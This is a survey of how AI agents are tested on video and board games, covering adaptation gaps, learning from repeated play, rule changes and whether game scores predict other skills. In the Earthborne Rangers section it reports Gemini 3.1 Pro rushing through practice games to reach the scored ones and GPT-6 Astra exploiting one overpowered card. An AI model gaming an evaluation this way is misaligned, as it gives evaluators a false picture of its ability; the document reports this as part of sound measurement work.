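1. They collected 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept popular, highly rated games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out those that would work as short games with a score and without specialist knowledge.
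2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. An automated tester looked for bugs, then one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix. A game took about half an hour to make.
3. Three people rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, including memory, planning and learning how an unfamiliar world works.

They published 10% of the games and kept the rest private. The same process can make new games as the charts change, and human players can suggest variants with different mechanics.

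For the human comparison, 106 people recruited online each played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times. The game paused after every second of play, and the model planned the next second in five short segments. The model could keep notes on a scratchpad.

Each game has its own scoring system, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale:

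normalized score = 100 × model's score / median human score

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on all 100 games, each limited to between 1 and 10,000. The best model scored 8.5, where 100 is the human median. Differences among the top six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were not statistically significant.

Complete failures lower the geometric mean sharply. A model that scores 1 on 35 games and 20 on the other 65 has an ordinary average of about 13 but a geometric mean of only 7 (20^0.65). The real results follow roughly this pattern. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games, scored 10% to 30% of the human median in most of the others, and beat the median person in a few easy ones. The 8.5 figure is therefore a poor guide to how a model does in any particular game.

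The models did worst in games that relied heavily on memory, planning or learning the world's rules. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for their poor performance, because they did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play two minutes of a game.

AI GameStore is limited as a test of adaptation because its games are only partly new. People who compared video clips gave the new versions an average rating of 85.6 for how closely their mechanics matched the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. A model that knows how to play the original, or a person who has played it, could therefore use the same strategy. The results are best read as showing that people achieved much more than the models in two minutes with a fairly conventional game. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do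 considerably better, given how much ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen since.

### Slay the Spire 2 in its first month

Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026. The player fights monsters by playing cards, adds new cards to the deck after each fight, and starts over after dying. A blogger who had spent more than 200 hours on the original had Claude play the sequel that month, and describes the result in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026). The harness sent the model the complete state of the game as text, including a description of each effect. The model could keep notes within and between runs.

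Claude first played the Necrobinder, a new character whose skeletal companion, Osty, absorbs damage. One of the character's starting cards does extra damage equal to Osty's health, so strengthening Osty helps with both attack and defense. The game displayed Osty's effects in plain English every turn. But in four games, first with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then with Opus 4.6, neither model made Osty central to its strategy or beat the first boss.

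Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the original game, and did much better. It got through the first act and reached the boss of the second, a sandworm introduced in the sequel. The sandworm starts a timer at 4, which falls by one each turn, and gives the player cards that each raise it by one. There is a hint in the game that something will happen at zero. Playing one of these cards every turn would have held the timer steady, but Opus decided it would be safer to save its energy and see what happened, and it died in four turns.

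Opus's notes included useful facts about how enemies attack, but neither model wrote down what was unclear or planned a way to find out. Some of Sonnet's notes mentioned items from an earlier run, and Opus later acted as if it still had them. Opus also kept reopening card rewards it had just declined, and reacted with surprise each time to finding the same cards.

The contrast between the characters is weak evidence that Claude was relying on knowledge of the first game. The blogger ran only a handful of games, and Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder games but none of the Ironclad games. The Necrobinder is also more complicated, so a person new to both games might have had the same trouble. A better test would give one model ten runs with each character and compare its results with those of people who had never played either game. The sandworm example is more persuasive because Opus met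 a new rule in the middle of a run that was otherwise going fairly well. Both models are now several generations old.

This case also shows why a new release is only partly unfamiliar. Opus skipped most new cards to keep its deck small. This strategy is sensible late in a run, when the deck is already strong, but ruinous at the start, when the player's cards are weak. The blogger suspects that the model learned the principle in training but not when it applies.

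### Lumine 2 and the effect of practice

Unlike Claude, a general model that was connected to Slay the Spire 2, Lumine 2 was trained specifically to play games. A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University released it in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, the team built it by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Lumine 2 takes only the screen as input, controls the keyboard and mouse, and plays in real time on one consumer graphics card.

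Zou (2026) reports that Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game, in 23.7 hours, compared with about 27 for the average player. It also finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. These results are notable because most general models are still too slow for live action games. Lumine 2's completion of the main story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion, is more relevant to adaptation because the expansion was absent from its training.

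The expansion Phantom Liberty is a fairly gentle test because it adds missions and places but keeps the controls, menus and most of the combat of the main game. It came out in 2023, so the text that Alibaba used to train Qwen could have included guides to it, even though the recorded gameplay did not include the expansion. The unseen games Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero are further from the training set in that they are separate titles, but Honkai comes from the studio behind Genshin Impact, in which Lumine 2 completed a whole storyline. Zou reports hours of meaningful progress in the unseen games but does not claim that Lumine 2 finished them. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, adds that Lumine 2's performance varies by game and that it can be rather clumsy.

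An evaluator should report results for general models separately from results for models trained on games, such as Lumine 2. A general model's score shows what it can do with broad knowledge and a harness, and the main concern is what it has already read about the game. For Lumine 2, a score in an unseen game shows how much thousands of hours of practice in other games helps, but mainly depends on how closely the game resembles the 134 in training. Running the original Qwen model with the same controls would show how much the practice added. Leaving every game from one studio or genre out of training would show how well the practice transfers to less similar games.

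The two kinds of player also suit different jobs. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) compares the original Lumine with Buddy, an agent that gives an ordinary model direct access to the game's state. Lumine can test combat that depends on fast reactions. Developers can assemble Buddy from existing parts and use it on a game they haven't released. Buddy can't rely on guides to an unreleased game, but it avoids most of the work of perception because it receives the state data.

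According to Zou, Lumine 2's recurring failures now come mainly from memory and in-context learning (learning from what happens during play, without changes to the model's weights) rather than from poor control of the character. Lumine 2 keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and a longer one covering several minutes, so it may lose a clue from an hour ago unless the game shows it again. Big-budget games usually mark the next objective on the screen, which makes up for much of this. Turning those markers off in a game Lumine 2 can already finish would be a simple way to measure how much it depends on them.

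## Testing adaptation with repeated play and changed rules

One run in an unfamiliar game shows how an agent copes at first, but not whether it improves with practice or can abandon a plan that has stopped working. To measure improvement, an evaluator can have the agent play the same game many times and calculate the slope of its scores across those runs. To measure flexibility, the evaluator can change one condition of a familiar task and see how far the agent's success rate drops.

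### The slope and the drop

The slope is the average change in score from one game to the next, taken from the straight line that best fits the scores. An agent that scores 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 has a slope of 0.7 points per game. An agent that scores 18 out of 20 every time has a slope of zero, but it may have little left to learn, so a report should also give the starting score.

Slopes are also unreliable when an agent uses its practice games to explore, because it may try an odd strategy, score badly and still learn something valuable. A better measure is the agent's score after practice minus its score without practice. Snorkel AI's *continual learning bench* calls this kind of difference the gain, and its baseline is the same system with no memory of earlier tasks.

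The drop after a change is the adaptation gap:

adaptation gap = success rate on the base task − success rate on the changed task

Suppose a rule change lowers agent A's score from 60% to 45% and agent B's from 40% to 38%. A loses 15 points and B loses 2, so A adapts less well, though it still scores higher on the changed task. A is the better choice for anyone who only needs the changed task done. But if a second change lowered each agent's score by as much as the first, A would fall to 30% and B only to 36%.

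The gap can mislead when agents have very different success rates on the base task, since an agent that always fails that task has a gap of zero. It helps to calculate the share of its success that each agent keeps, which is 75% for A and 95% for B. Readers can work out both measures if the report gives both success rates.

Gaps take many attempts to measure because each one is the difference between two noisy success rates. With 100 attempts at each task, the 95% confidence interval for A's gap runs from about 1 to 29 points. The 13-point difference between the two agents' gaps would be statistically significant only if each agent made about 220 attempts at each task.

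### Where an agent keeps what it learns

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during play. Anything the agent learns has to go somewhere else, unless the developers train the model again. There are four main places:

- The context, which is everything the model receives with a request, including its earlier actions and sometimes its reasoning. It can be very detailed, but the harness has to shorten it in a long run.
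- Written notes, which outlast the context but contain only what the model thought to write down.
- Saved code, such as the helper programs that the Gemini 4 agents shared in Minecraft. Code applies a lesson every time it runs, whether or not the model remembers the lesson.
- Updated weights, as in Lumine 2, which practiced on other games before it met the unseen ones.

The information an agent retains can greatly affect its score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with its hidden reasoning preserved than with notes alone.

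In the StarSkirmish contest, models can adapt by revising the saved code of their StarCraft bots after practice games. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. This is consistent with learning from practice, but stronger models may also play more of these games because they work faster or choose better opponents. Scoring each bot as it was before its first practice game would show how much practice improved its score.

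### Earthborne Rangers

The research group Epoch AI has run one of the most detailed tests of repeated play, using the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers instead of a video game. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized it, and it involves little spatial reasoning, so weak vision shouldn't hold them back.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Models played the game's opening segment 10 or 30 times. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play it once. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Their goal was to do well in the last fifth of the playthroughs, so they could use the earlier ones to learn.

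The maximum score was 21, one point for each objective, and an expert human scored 20. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower and showed no visible improvement over 30 playthroughs. The newer models beat those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

Most of the models' tactical mistakes involved fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and could play fewer than eight rounds a day, while random play lost 3.5 cards per round.

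The agents also explored too little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but every model used its most common type in at least half of its practice playthroughs.

The researchers gave the agents an expert's strategy guide to test whether they could use good advice. With it, the agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a more specific guide later had a larger effect. The agents had therefore missed lessons they could have used, but even with the first guide they performed well below the expert.

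Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why a raw slope is risky. In playthroughs 21 to 24, it ended each game as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure, which the group adopted later in July:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs with no practice

The second term comes from separate runs in which the agent knows that it has only two playthroughs and that both count.

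Newer models have improved with practice, unlike those tested in July, whose learning scores were zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

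The human comparison is a little uneven. Epoch AI compares the last two playthroughs of each of 13 people with their own first two, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. The players knew that their early playthroughs wouldn't count, so they might have taken them less seriously and appeared to learn more than they did. The researchers read the play records and saw no sign of this.

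An agent can also score highly without improving steadily. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra earned a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very strong card, which the best human player also used. The card let the agent avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Epoch AI has since removed the card from the game and the rulebook. An evaluator could instead let an agent practice with such a card and ban the card halfway through, to test whether the agent can recover after losing its best strategy.

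In the standard test, agents can keep lessons only in context and notes, so how the harness manages context strongly affects their scores. When the harness condensed the history at 250,000 tokens rather than when the context was nearly full, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal about 2.5 to 3 objectives, as much as most models gained from practice in October. A learning score is therefore meaningful only if the runs with and without practice use the same setting.

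An outside audit by Generality Labs found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in place. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That choice is reasonable for a test of how models behave without special help. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model could learn should try the auditors' suggestion.

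Fatigue per round is useful on its own because players can get better at a skill before their score rises. In *Guo ら*, a Japanese summary of a study by Yingying Guo and colleagues, Fukai (2026) describes a test that measured how players chose their moves instead of how often they won. Thirty-two students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Within about ten matches, most had shifted from taking the largest immediate gain toward planning ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on a measure specific to their game.

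Guo and colleagues applied the same measures to four "self-evolving" agents, which try to learn from their own play. The agents' improvements were brief and inconsistent. They reflected on their games but failed to turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

### GameVerse: watching a failure and trying again

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GameVerse*, tested whether a vision-language model can learn from video between two attempts at a game. The procedure has four steps:

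1. The agent plays, and the harness records the screens that led to its failure.
2. The harness finds a video of an expert playing the same game.
3. The model watches both recordings, compares them and writes down short lessons.
4. The harness adds the lessons to the model's standing instructions, and the agent tries again.

The lessons are written notes that stay in the context throughout the next attempt. In ten of the 15 games, the agent otherwise received only the current screenshot and its last step.

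Seven models played with a mouse and keyboard. The table gives averages over all 15 games, calculated from the published scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Player | Score without the videos | Gain with the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 6.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 30.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 1.7 |
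| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3 | 1.0 |
| People new to the games | 69.0 | 20.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain more, but their evidence is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash started near the top and gained the least, and the smaller Qwen model gained more than the larger one. Almost half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's total gain came from Snake, where its score rose from 24.2 to 68.4.

The models gained more in games that waited for them:

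| Kind of game | Examples | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based grid | 2048, Tic-Tac-Toe | 3.8 |
| Other untimed games, fixed route | Angry Birds, Slay the Spire | 4.6 |
| Other untimed games, open route | Ace Attorney, Civilization VI | 4.5 |
| Real-time, single goal | Snake, Plants vs. Zombies | 2.2 |
| Real-time, open goals | Genshin Impact, Red Dead Redemption 2 | 1.3 |

The gain in real-time games with a single goal would be close to zero without Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement in Snake. In Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, all seven models scored 14.3 with and without the videos, while people new to the game improved from 63.3 to 88.2 with them.

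Some of the lessons were good. In 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it should keep the largest tile in a corner and swipe in only three directions, and in one example its score rose from about 1,900 to 5,960. In other games the models wrote down the right idea but couldn't carry it out. When four models played four of the games with high-level commands instead of a mouse and keyboard, the average gain rose from about 3.8 points to 8.7, apparently because clumsy controls had kept the models from using some of what they had learned.

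The expert video complicates the result because watching someone else win is a form of instruction, not experience. In three games with high-level commands, the researchers tested the two videos separately:

| Lessons based on | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No videos | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| Own failure only | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| Expert video only | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Both | 65.5 | 76.7 |
| Both, with lessons written by the other model | 59.1 | 72.6 |

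GPT-4o mini learned mostly from the expert, and Qwen mostly from its own failure. For an evaluator interested in learning from experience, the relevant figures are the "own failure" gains of 5.2 and 11.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is applying lessons, because GPT-4o mini gained less from Qwen's lessons than from its own. But Qwen's lessons raised its score by 13.5 points, so better lessons can help a weaker model. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the progress in Earthborne Rangers suggests that current models would gain more.

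### Changing one condition outside games

The clearest measurements of the adaptation gap come from ordinary computer work. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that type commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. The agents had to complete a task after the researchers had secretly changed something the agents were likely to take for granted. For example, an agent might plan to save its results in a certain folder and find that the folder no longer accepts new files.

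A random change might not affect the agent, or might make the task impossible. To avoid both problems, the researchers had GPT-5.5 solve each task, then list what the solution depended on and break one of those assumptions. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 could solve the task without being told about the change. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same.

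Seven models attempted the tasks five times each. These are the success rates on 140 pairs of tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals:

| Model | Base task | Changed task | Adaptation gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
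| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

Every model also did worse on the changed tasks in two other collections. The average gap was 26.0 points in one and 16.5 in the other, compared with 30.7 on Endless Terminals.

Singh and colleagues conclude that skill at the base tasks poorly predicts adaptation. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the base tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones. However, models with high base scores did generally score higher on the changed tasks too. Base score was a much worse predictor of the gap between a model's base and changed scores. The correlation between base score and this gap was −0.69 on Endless Terminals but only −0.36 and −0.08 on the other two collections, and seven models are too few to estimate it precisely.

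Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had similar gaps on the hardest collection, at 14.3 and 12.0 points, but Mistral had lost two thirds of its successes and DeepSeek less than a fifth. GPT-5.5 may also have had an advantage throughout, because every changed task was one it had solved.

The researchers ran a third version to measure how much of the difficulty lay in discovering the change. Its instructions described the change without saying what to do about it. This closed 72% of the gap on average. The rest remained because agents struggled to work around the change even when they knew about it.

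Agents often noticed that something was wrong but did not act on it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 also labeled these records.

More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

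### What training changed

In these tests, an agent could use what it learned only within the same attempt. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to update the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B. They compared training on ordinary tasks with training on sets of the same size in which half the tasks contained a change. None of the training tasks appeared in the test.

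| Training | Base task | Changed task | Adaptation gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, with a different learning method (ECHO) | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Ordinary and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
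| The same, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Training on ordinary tasks raised success on changed tasks from 7.1% to 11.1%, although it widened the gap between the two. Success on changed tasks remained the same share of success on ordinary tasks. With ECHO, the gap also grew, but that share nearly doubled. Reporting only the gap would have made both kinds of training look harmful.

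Practice with changed tasks helped much more, with little or no loss on the base tasks. In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding particular patterns of these labels added less than a point or, in one case, cut success on the changed tasks to 25.1%.

Training on changed tasks made the model better at handling surprises like those in its training, but the benefit carried over only weakly to a harder collection. Success on changed tasks there rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to at most 5.0% with training on changed tasks.

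### Changing a rule in a game

The same method would work well in a famous game, where an agent can normally rely on what it already knows instead of adapting. If the evaluator changes a well-documented rule, that knowledge will lead the agent to the wrong action. In Minecraft, for example, players smelt iron in a furnace, which they normally build from stone. An evaluator could disable the furnace recipe and leave a working furnace in a nearby village. The agent would have to notice that the recipe fails, stop retrying it and look for another way to smelt iron.

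Before testing any agent, the evaluator should confirm that the usual method fails after the rule change, that another method works, and that a player can discover both facts during the game. Testing the agent on a version that announces the change would help show whether it had trouble noticing the problem or solving it.

The evaluator can then use repeated play to measure how quickly an agent recovers from a rule change. The agent might play ten games under the normal rules and ten with the changed rule, while the evaluator records how far its score drops and how many games it needs to regain its earlier level. A control group that plays all 20 games under the normal rules would show how much the agent would have improved without the change.

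Notes from the first ten games could make it harder for the agent to adapt to the changed rule, because they would still include instructions to build a furnace. The evaluator can test this by clearing the notes for half the agents when the rule changes. If those agents recover faster, the others are probably relying too much on their old notes.

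## What a game score says about ability outside the game

Evaluators usually want a game score to tell them something about other work. Suppose an agent finishes Minecraft, and an evaluator concludes that it could manage a week-long software project. The evaluator is relying on three premises:

1. Finishing Minecraft requires long-term planning.
2. This agent finished because it planned well.
3. Planning that works in Minecraft also works in a software project.

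A high game score may not show that an agent can plan well outside the game. The game might reward speed more than planning, the harness might have done the planning, or the agent might plan well with blocks in the game but badly with deadlines outside it. Each of these problems can occur without the other two.

### Does the game need the skill?

Designers usually decide which skills a game needs by thinking about how people play it. For Sokoban, *lmgame-Bench* lists visual perception, spatial reasoning and long-term planning. A model might solve the puzzles in some other way, so a list like this is a guess until someone checks it.

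To check whether their game scores reflected ability outside the games, Hu and colleagues ranked eight models on the games and on 20 established benchmarks, which covered factual knowledge, physics, math, programming, vision, language and puzzles. For each pair of tests they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when both tests put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. The Sokoban ranking was similar to the rankings in math and programming. The Tetris and 2048 rankings were similar to those on puzzle benchmarks, the Candy Crush ranking to those in programming, and the Ace Attorney ranking to those in language. They left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much between runs.

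They also built a statistical model that predicts a game's ranking from the models' rankings in five areas:

game rank = b + w₁ × language + w₂ × physics + w₃ × vision + w₄ × math + w₅ × coding

A larger weight w means the area matters more to the prediction, and b is a constant. The last column shows how well the predicted rankings matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Game | Language | Physics | Vision | Math | Coding | Match (r) |
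|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| Candy Crush | 0.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| Tetris | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| 2048 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

Language has its largest weight in Ace Attorney, as one would expect, since the game is mostly reading. But the paper also attributes the 2048 ranking to math and coding, even though the prediction for 2048 is poor and gives coding no weight.

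Eight models are too few for firm conclusions. The formula has six adjustable numbers and only eight rankings to fit, so it can match almost any ranking. If the five areas were random numbers, an ordinary regression of this size would typically reach an r of about 0.87, as good as the result for every game except Sokoban. All the published weights are zero or positive, which suggests that the researchers ruled out negative ones. That would make a chance match less likely, but it could still happen fairly easily.

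The simple correlations have a similar problem. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.94. Thirty models would narrow that to roughly 0.45 to 0.85. With about 100 game-benchmark pairs to compare, a few would also look significant by chance.

Even a solid correlation would not show which skill a game and a benchmark share, because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Five of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With the harness, those five solved some of Sokoban and the other three scored zero. Any benchmark on which written reasoning helps will therefore correlate with Sokoban, even if the two share no more specific skill.

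Another analysis in the same paper looked for a few hidden abilities that could account for all the scores. It linked Candy Crush to recognizing visual patterns, but the formula above gives vision almost no weight in that game, so the exact mixture of abilities behind each game is still uncertain. The safest reading is that the mixtures differ between games, and that Ace Attorney differs most from the rest.

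### Does the score reflect the skill?

An agent can score well in a game without having a skill the game requires. Hu and colleagues found a clear case in Ace Attorney. Fans have transcribed the game's dialogue and put it online, and models whose output was closer to these transcripts scored higher, which suggests that they were partly remembering the trials. After the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason about the evidence, the correlation disappeared, and the new ranking agreed with separate ratings of how well the models reasoned.

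One study asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros. in order. A few did moderately well, but they weren't consistently the better players, so memory of the level probably didn't determine how the models ranked at playing the game.

Low scores can mislead as well. Slides on *lmgame-Bench* describe a model that correctly planned to jump over a pipe but chose the wrong jump length. It received a picture only after each action had finished, so if Mario was in mid-air, it couldn't tell how high he had jumped. Its score is weak evidence of whether it understood the obstacle. The team also had trouble with Pokémon Red, because battles were too easy to distinguish between the models and navigating from the raw picture was too hard.

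Harness effects also bear on this premise, since a map or a pathfinder can supply the skill that the evaluator hopes to measure. Evaluators can do more about it than about the other two premises, by hiding names, switching off parts of the harness and reading the records of play.

### Does the skill serve elsewhere?

One way to test the third premise is to train a model on a game and see what else improves. Hu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. One copy practiced Sokoban with a single box on a 6-by-6 board. Another practiced Tetris on a 4-by-4 board with two kinds of block and no rotation. Both learned by reinforcement learning, and both then took tests outside their game:

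- Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about restacking three blocks, which the model received in words, as a list or as a table
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems
- BIRD, which asks for a database query that answers a question
- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | No practice | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
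|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8 × 8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

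Practice on Sokoban more than tripled the score on the table version of Blocksworld and nearly doubled it on the list version. It did not improve the math score. The database score fell by 7.5 points, which is about as large a drop as chance would plausibly produce with 256 test questions.

All three versions of Blocksworld pose the same planning problem, yet after practicing Sokoban the model did not improve on the version written in words, although it had plenty of room to. If practice had made the model a better planner in general, it should have improved on that version too. Perhaps the model mainly got better at reading compact layouts of symbols, which is also how it received the Sokoban board.

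The WebShop gain depends on the form of the prompt, which weakens what looks like the best evidence that games predict useful work. The prompt in the main tests instructed the model to write out its reasoning before each answer. Without that instruction, the untrained model scored 37.9% on WebShop, about twice the Sokoban-trained model's score with it. A copy trained on Sokoban and tested without the instruction scored 43.8%, so the game accounted for at most about six points of improvement.

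The improvement in Sokoban itself is also much smaller when the untrained model is tested without the instruction, because it then scored 21.1% on the small board. The improvement shrinks less on Blocksworld presented as a table, where the untrained model scored 9.0% with the instruction and 12.8% without it, compared with 29.5% for the trained model.

The researchers also trained one copy on the math problems alone and one on an equal mixture of math and Sokoban. The math-only copy improved little or not at all on the spatial tasks. The copy trained on the mixture improved on both kinds of task, but it gained less in math than the math-only copy and less on the spatial tasks than the Sokoban-only copy.

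The experiment is good evidence that Sokoban and some other spatial puzzles share something a small model can learn. It is weaker evidence that a finished model's game score shows its ability elsewhere, which is what evaluators usually infer. To test that inference, a researcher would have to score a few dozen models on a game and check whether the scores predict success at tasks outside the game better than a general benchmark does.

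Failures are no easier to generalize from than successes. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on Zork, a text adventure from 1977, and found that they did badly even with their "thinking" settings on. The paper sensibly warns against mistaking success in one domain for progress toward general intelligence, but it treats failure at one game as evidence of broad limits in problem-solving. That inference depends on the same three premises.

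### Togelius's argument

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at NYU, has long argued that a wide range of games is a better test than any single game. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he wrote that video games challenge nearly every form of intelligence except perhaps bodily movement, and that an AI that could play almost any game and create a wide variety of them would be intelligent by any reasonable standard.

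In a more recent paper, he and his colleagues argue that AI is still far from this. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* sets out the case for each main type of system:

- Reinforcement learning produces superhuman players, but they need millions or billions of simulated games, and a small change in colors or positions can defeat them.
- Planning programs of the kind that play chess carry over better from game to game. But they have to simulate possible moves quickly and accurately, and most modern video games don't allow that.
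- Language models have broad knowledge but have trained mostly on text, not on sequences of game states and actions. Where they do succeed, people have often built elaborate tools for that particular game.

Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper as saying that when a language model plays a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure."

The paper proposes a standard that would change its authors' minds. An AI should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without having trained on them, after about as much playing time as a person would need, which is perhaps tens of hours for a skilled person. The paper calls this "a very hard challenge that we are nowhere near solving."

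The time limit exists because specialist programs get far more practice than people do. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the program Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself before it beat a four-time world champion at the board game Stratego, winning 15 games, losing one and drawing four. At half an hour a game, a person would need more than 9,000 years of nonstop play to get through that many games.

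Part of the human advantage comes from already knowing what doors, ladders and fire do, and game designers rely on this knowledge. In Mobile Dev Memo's *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*, Togelius adds that a well-designed game teaches people how to play it. A new game is therefore easier for people than its newness suggests.

The proposed standard would need a definition of winning for popular games such as Counter-Strike 2, which are endless competitions between players. It also expects an agent to do well at all 100 games, which few people could do. It would be fairer to compare the agent with typical newcomers in each game separately and report how many games it passes.

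In a smaller version of the challenge, the programmer vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that beats the Steam game Gambonanza on its own and without prior knowledge of it. He first won after about two hours of casual play.

### What the finished games answer

Agents finished several large games in the autumn of 2026. A Gemini 4 team beat Minecraft's final boss, GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, and Lumine 2 finished Cyberpunk 2077. *【実体験】生成AIはすでに「パラドゲー」すらクリアできる* (FUN, 2026) describes an AI operating a PC to clear a historical strategy game from Paradox, a publisher known for complex games.

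These runs resolve the doubt about length by showing that a language-model agent can now pursue one goal through a day or more of play and recover after losing its progress. The time limit in Togelius's standard is also no longer the main obstacle, since Portal and Minecraft each took about a day of real time, though Minecraft had four players.

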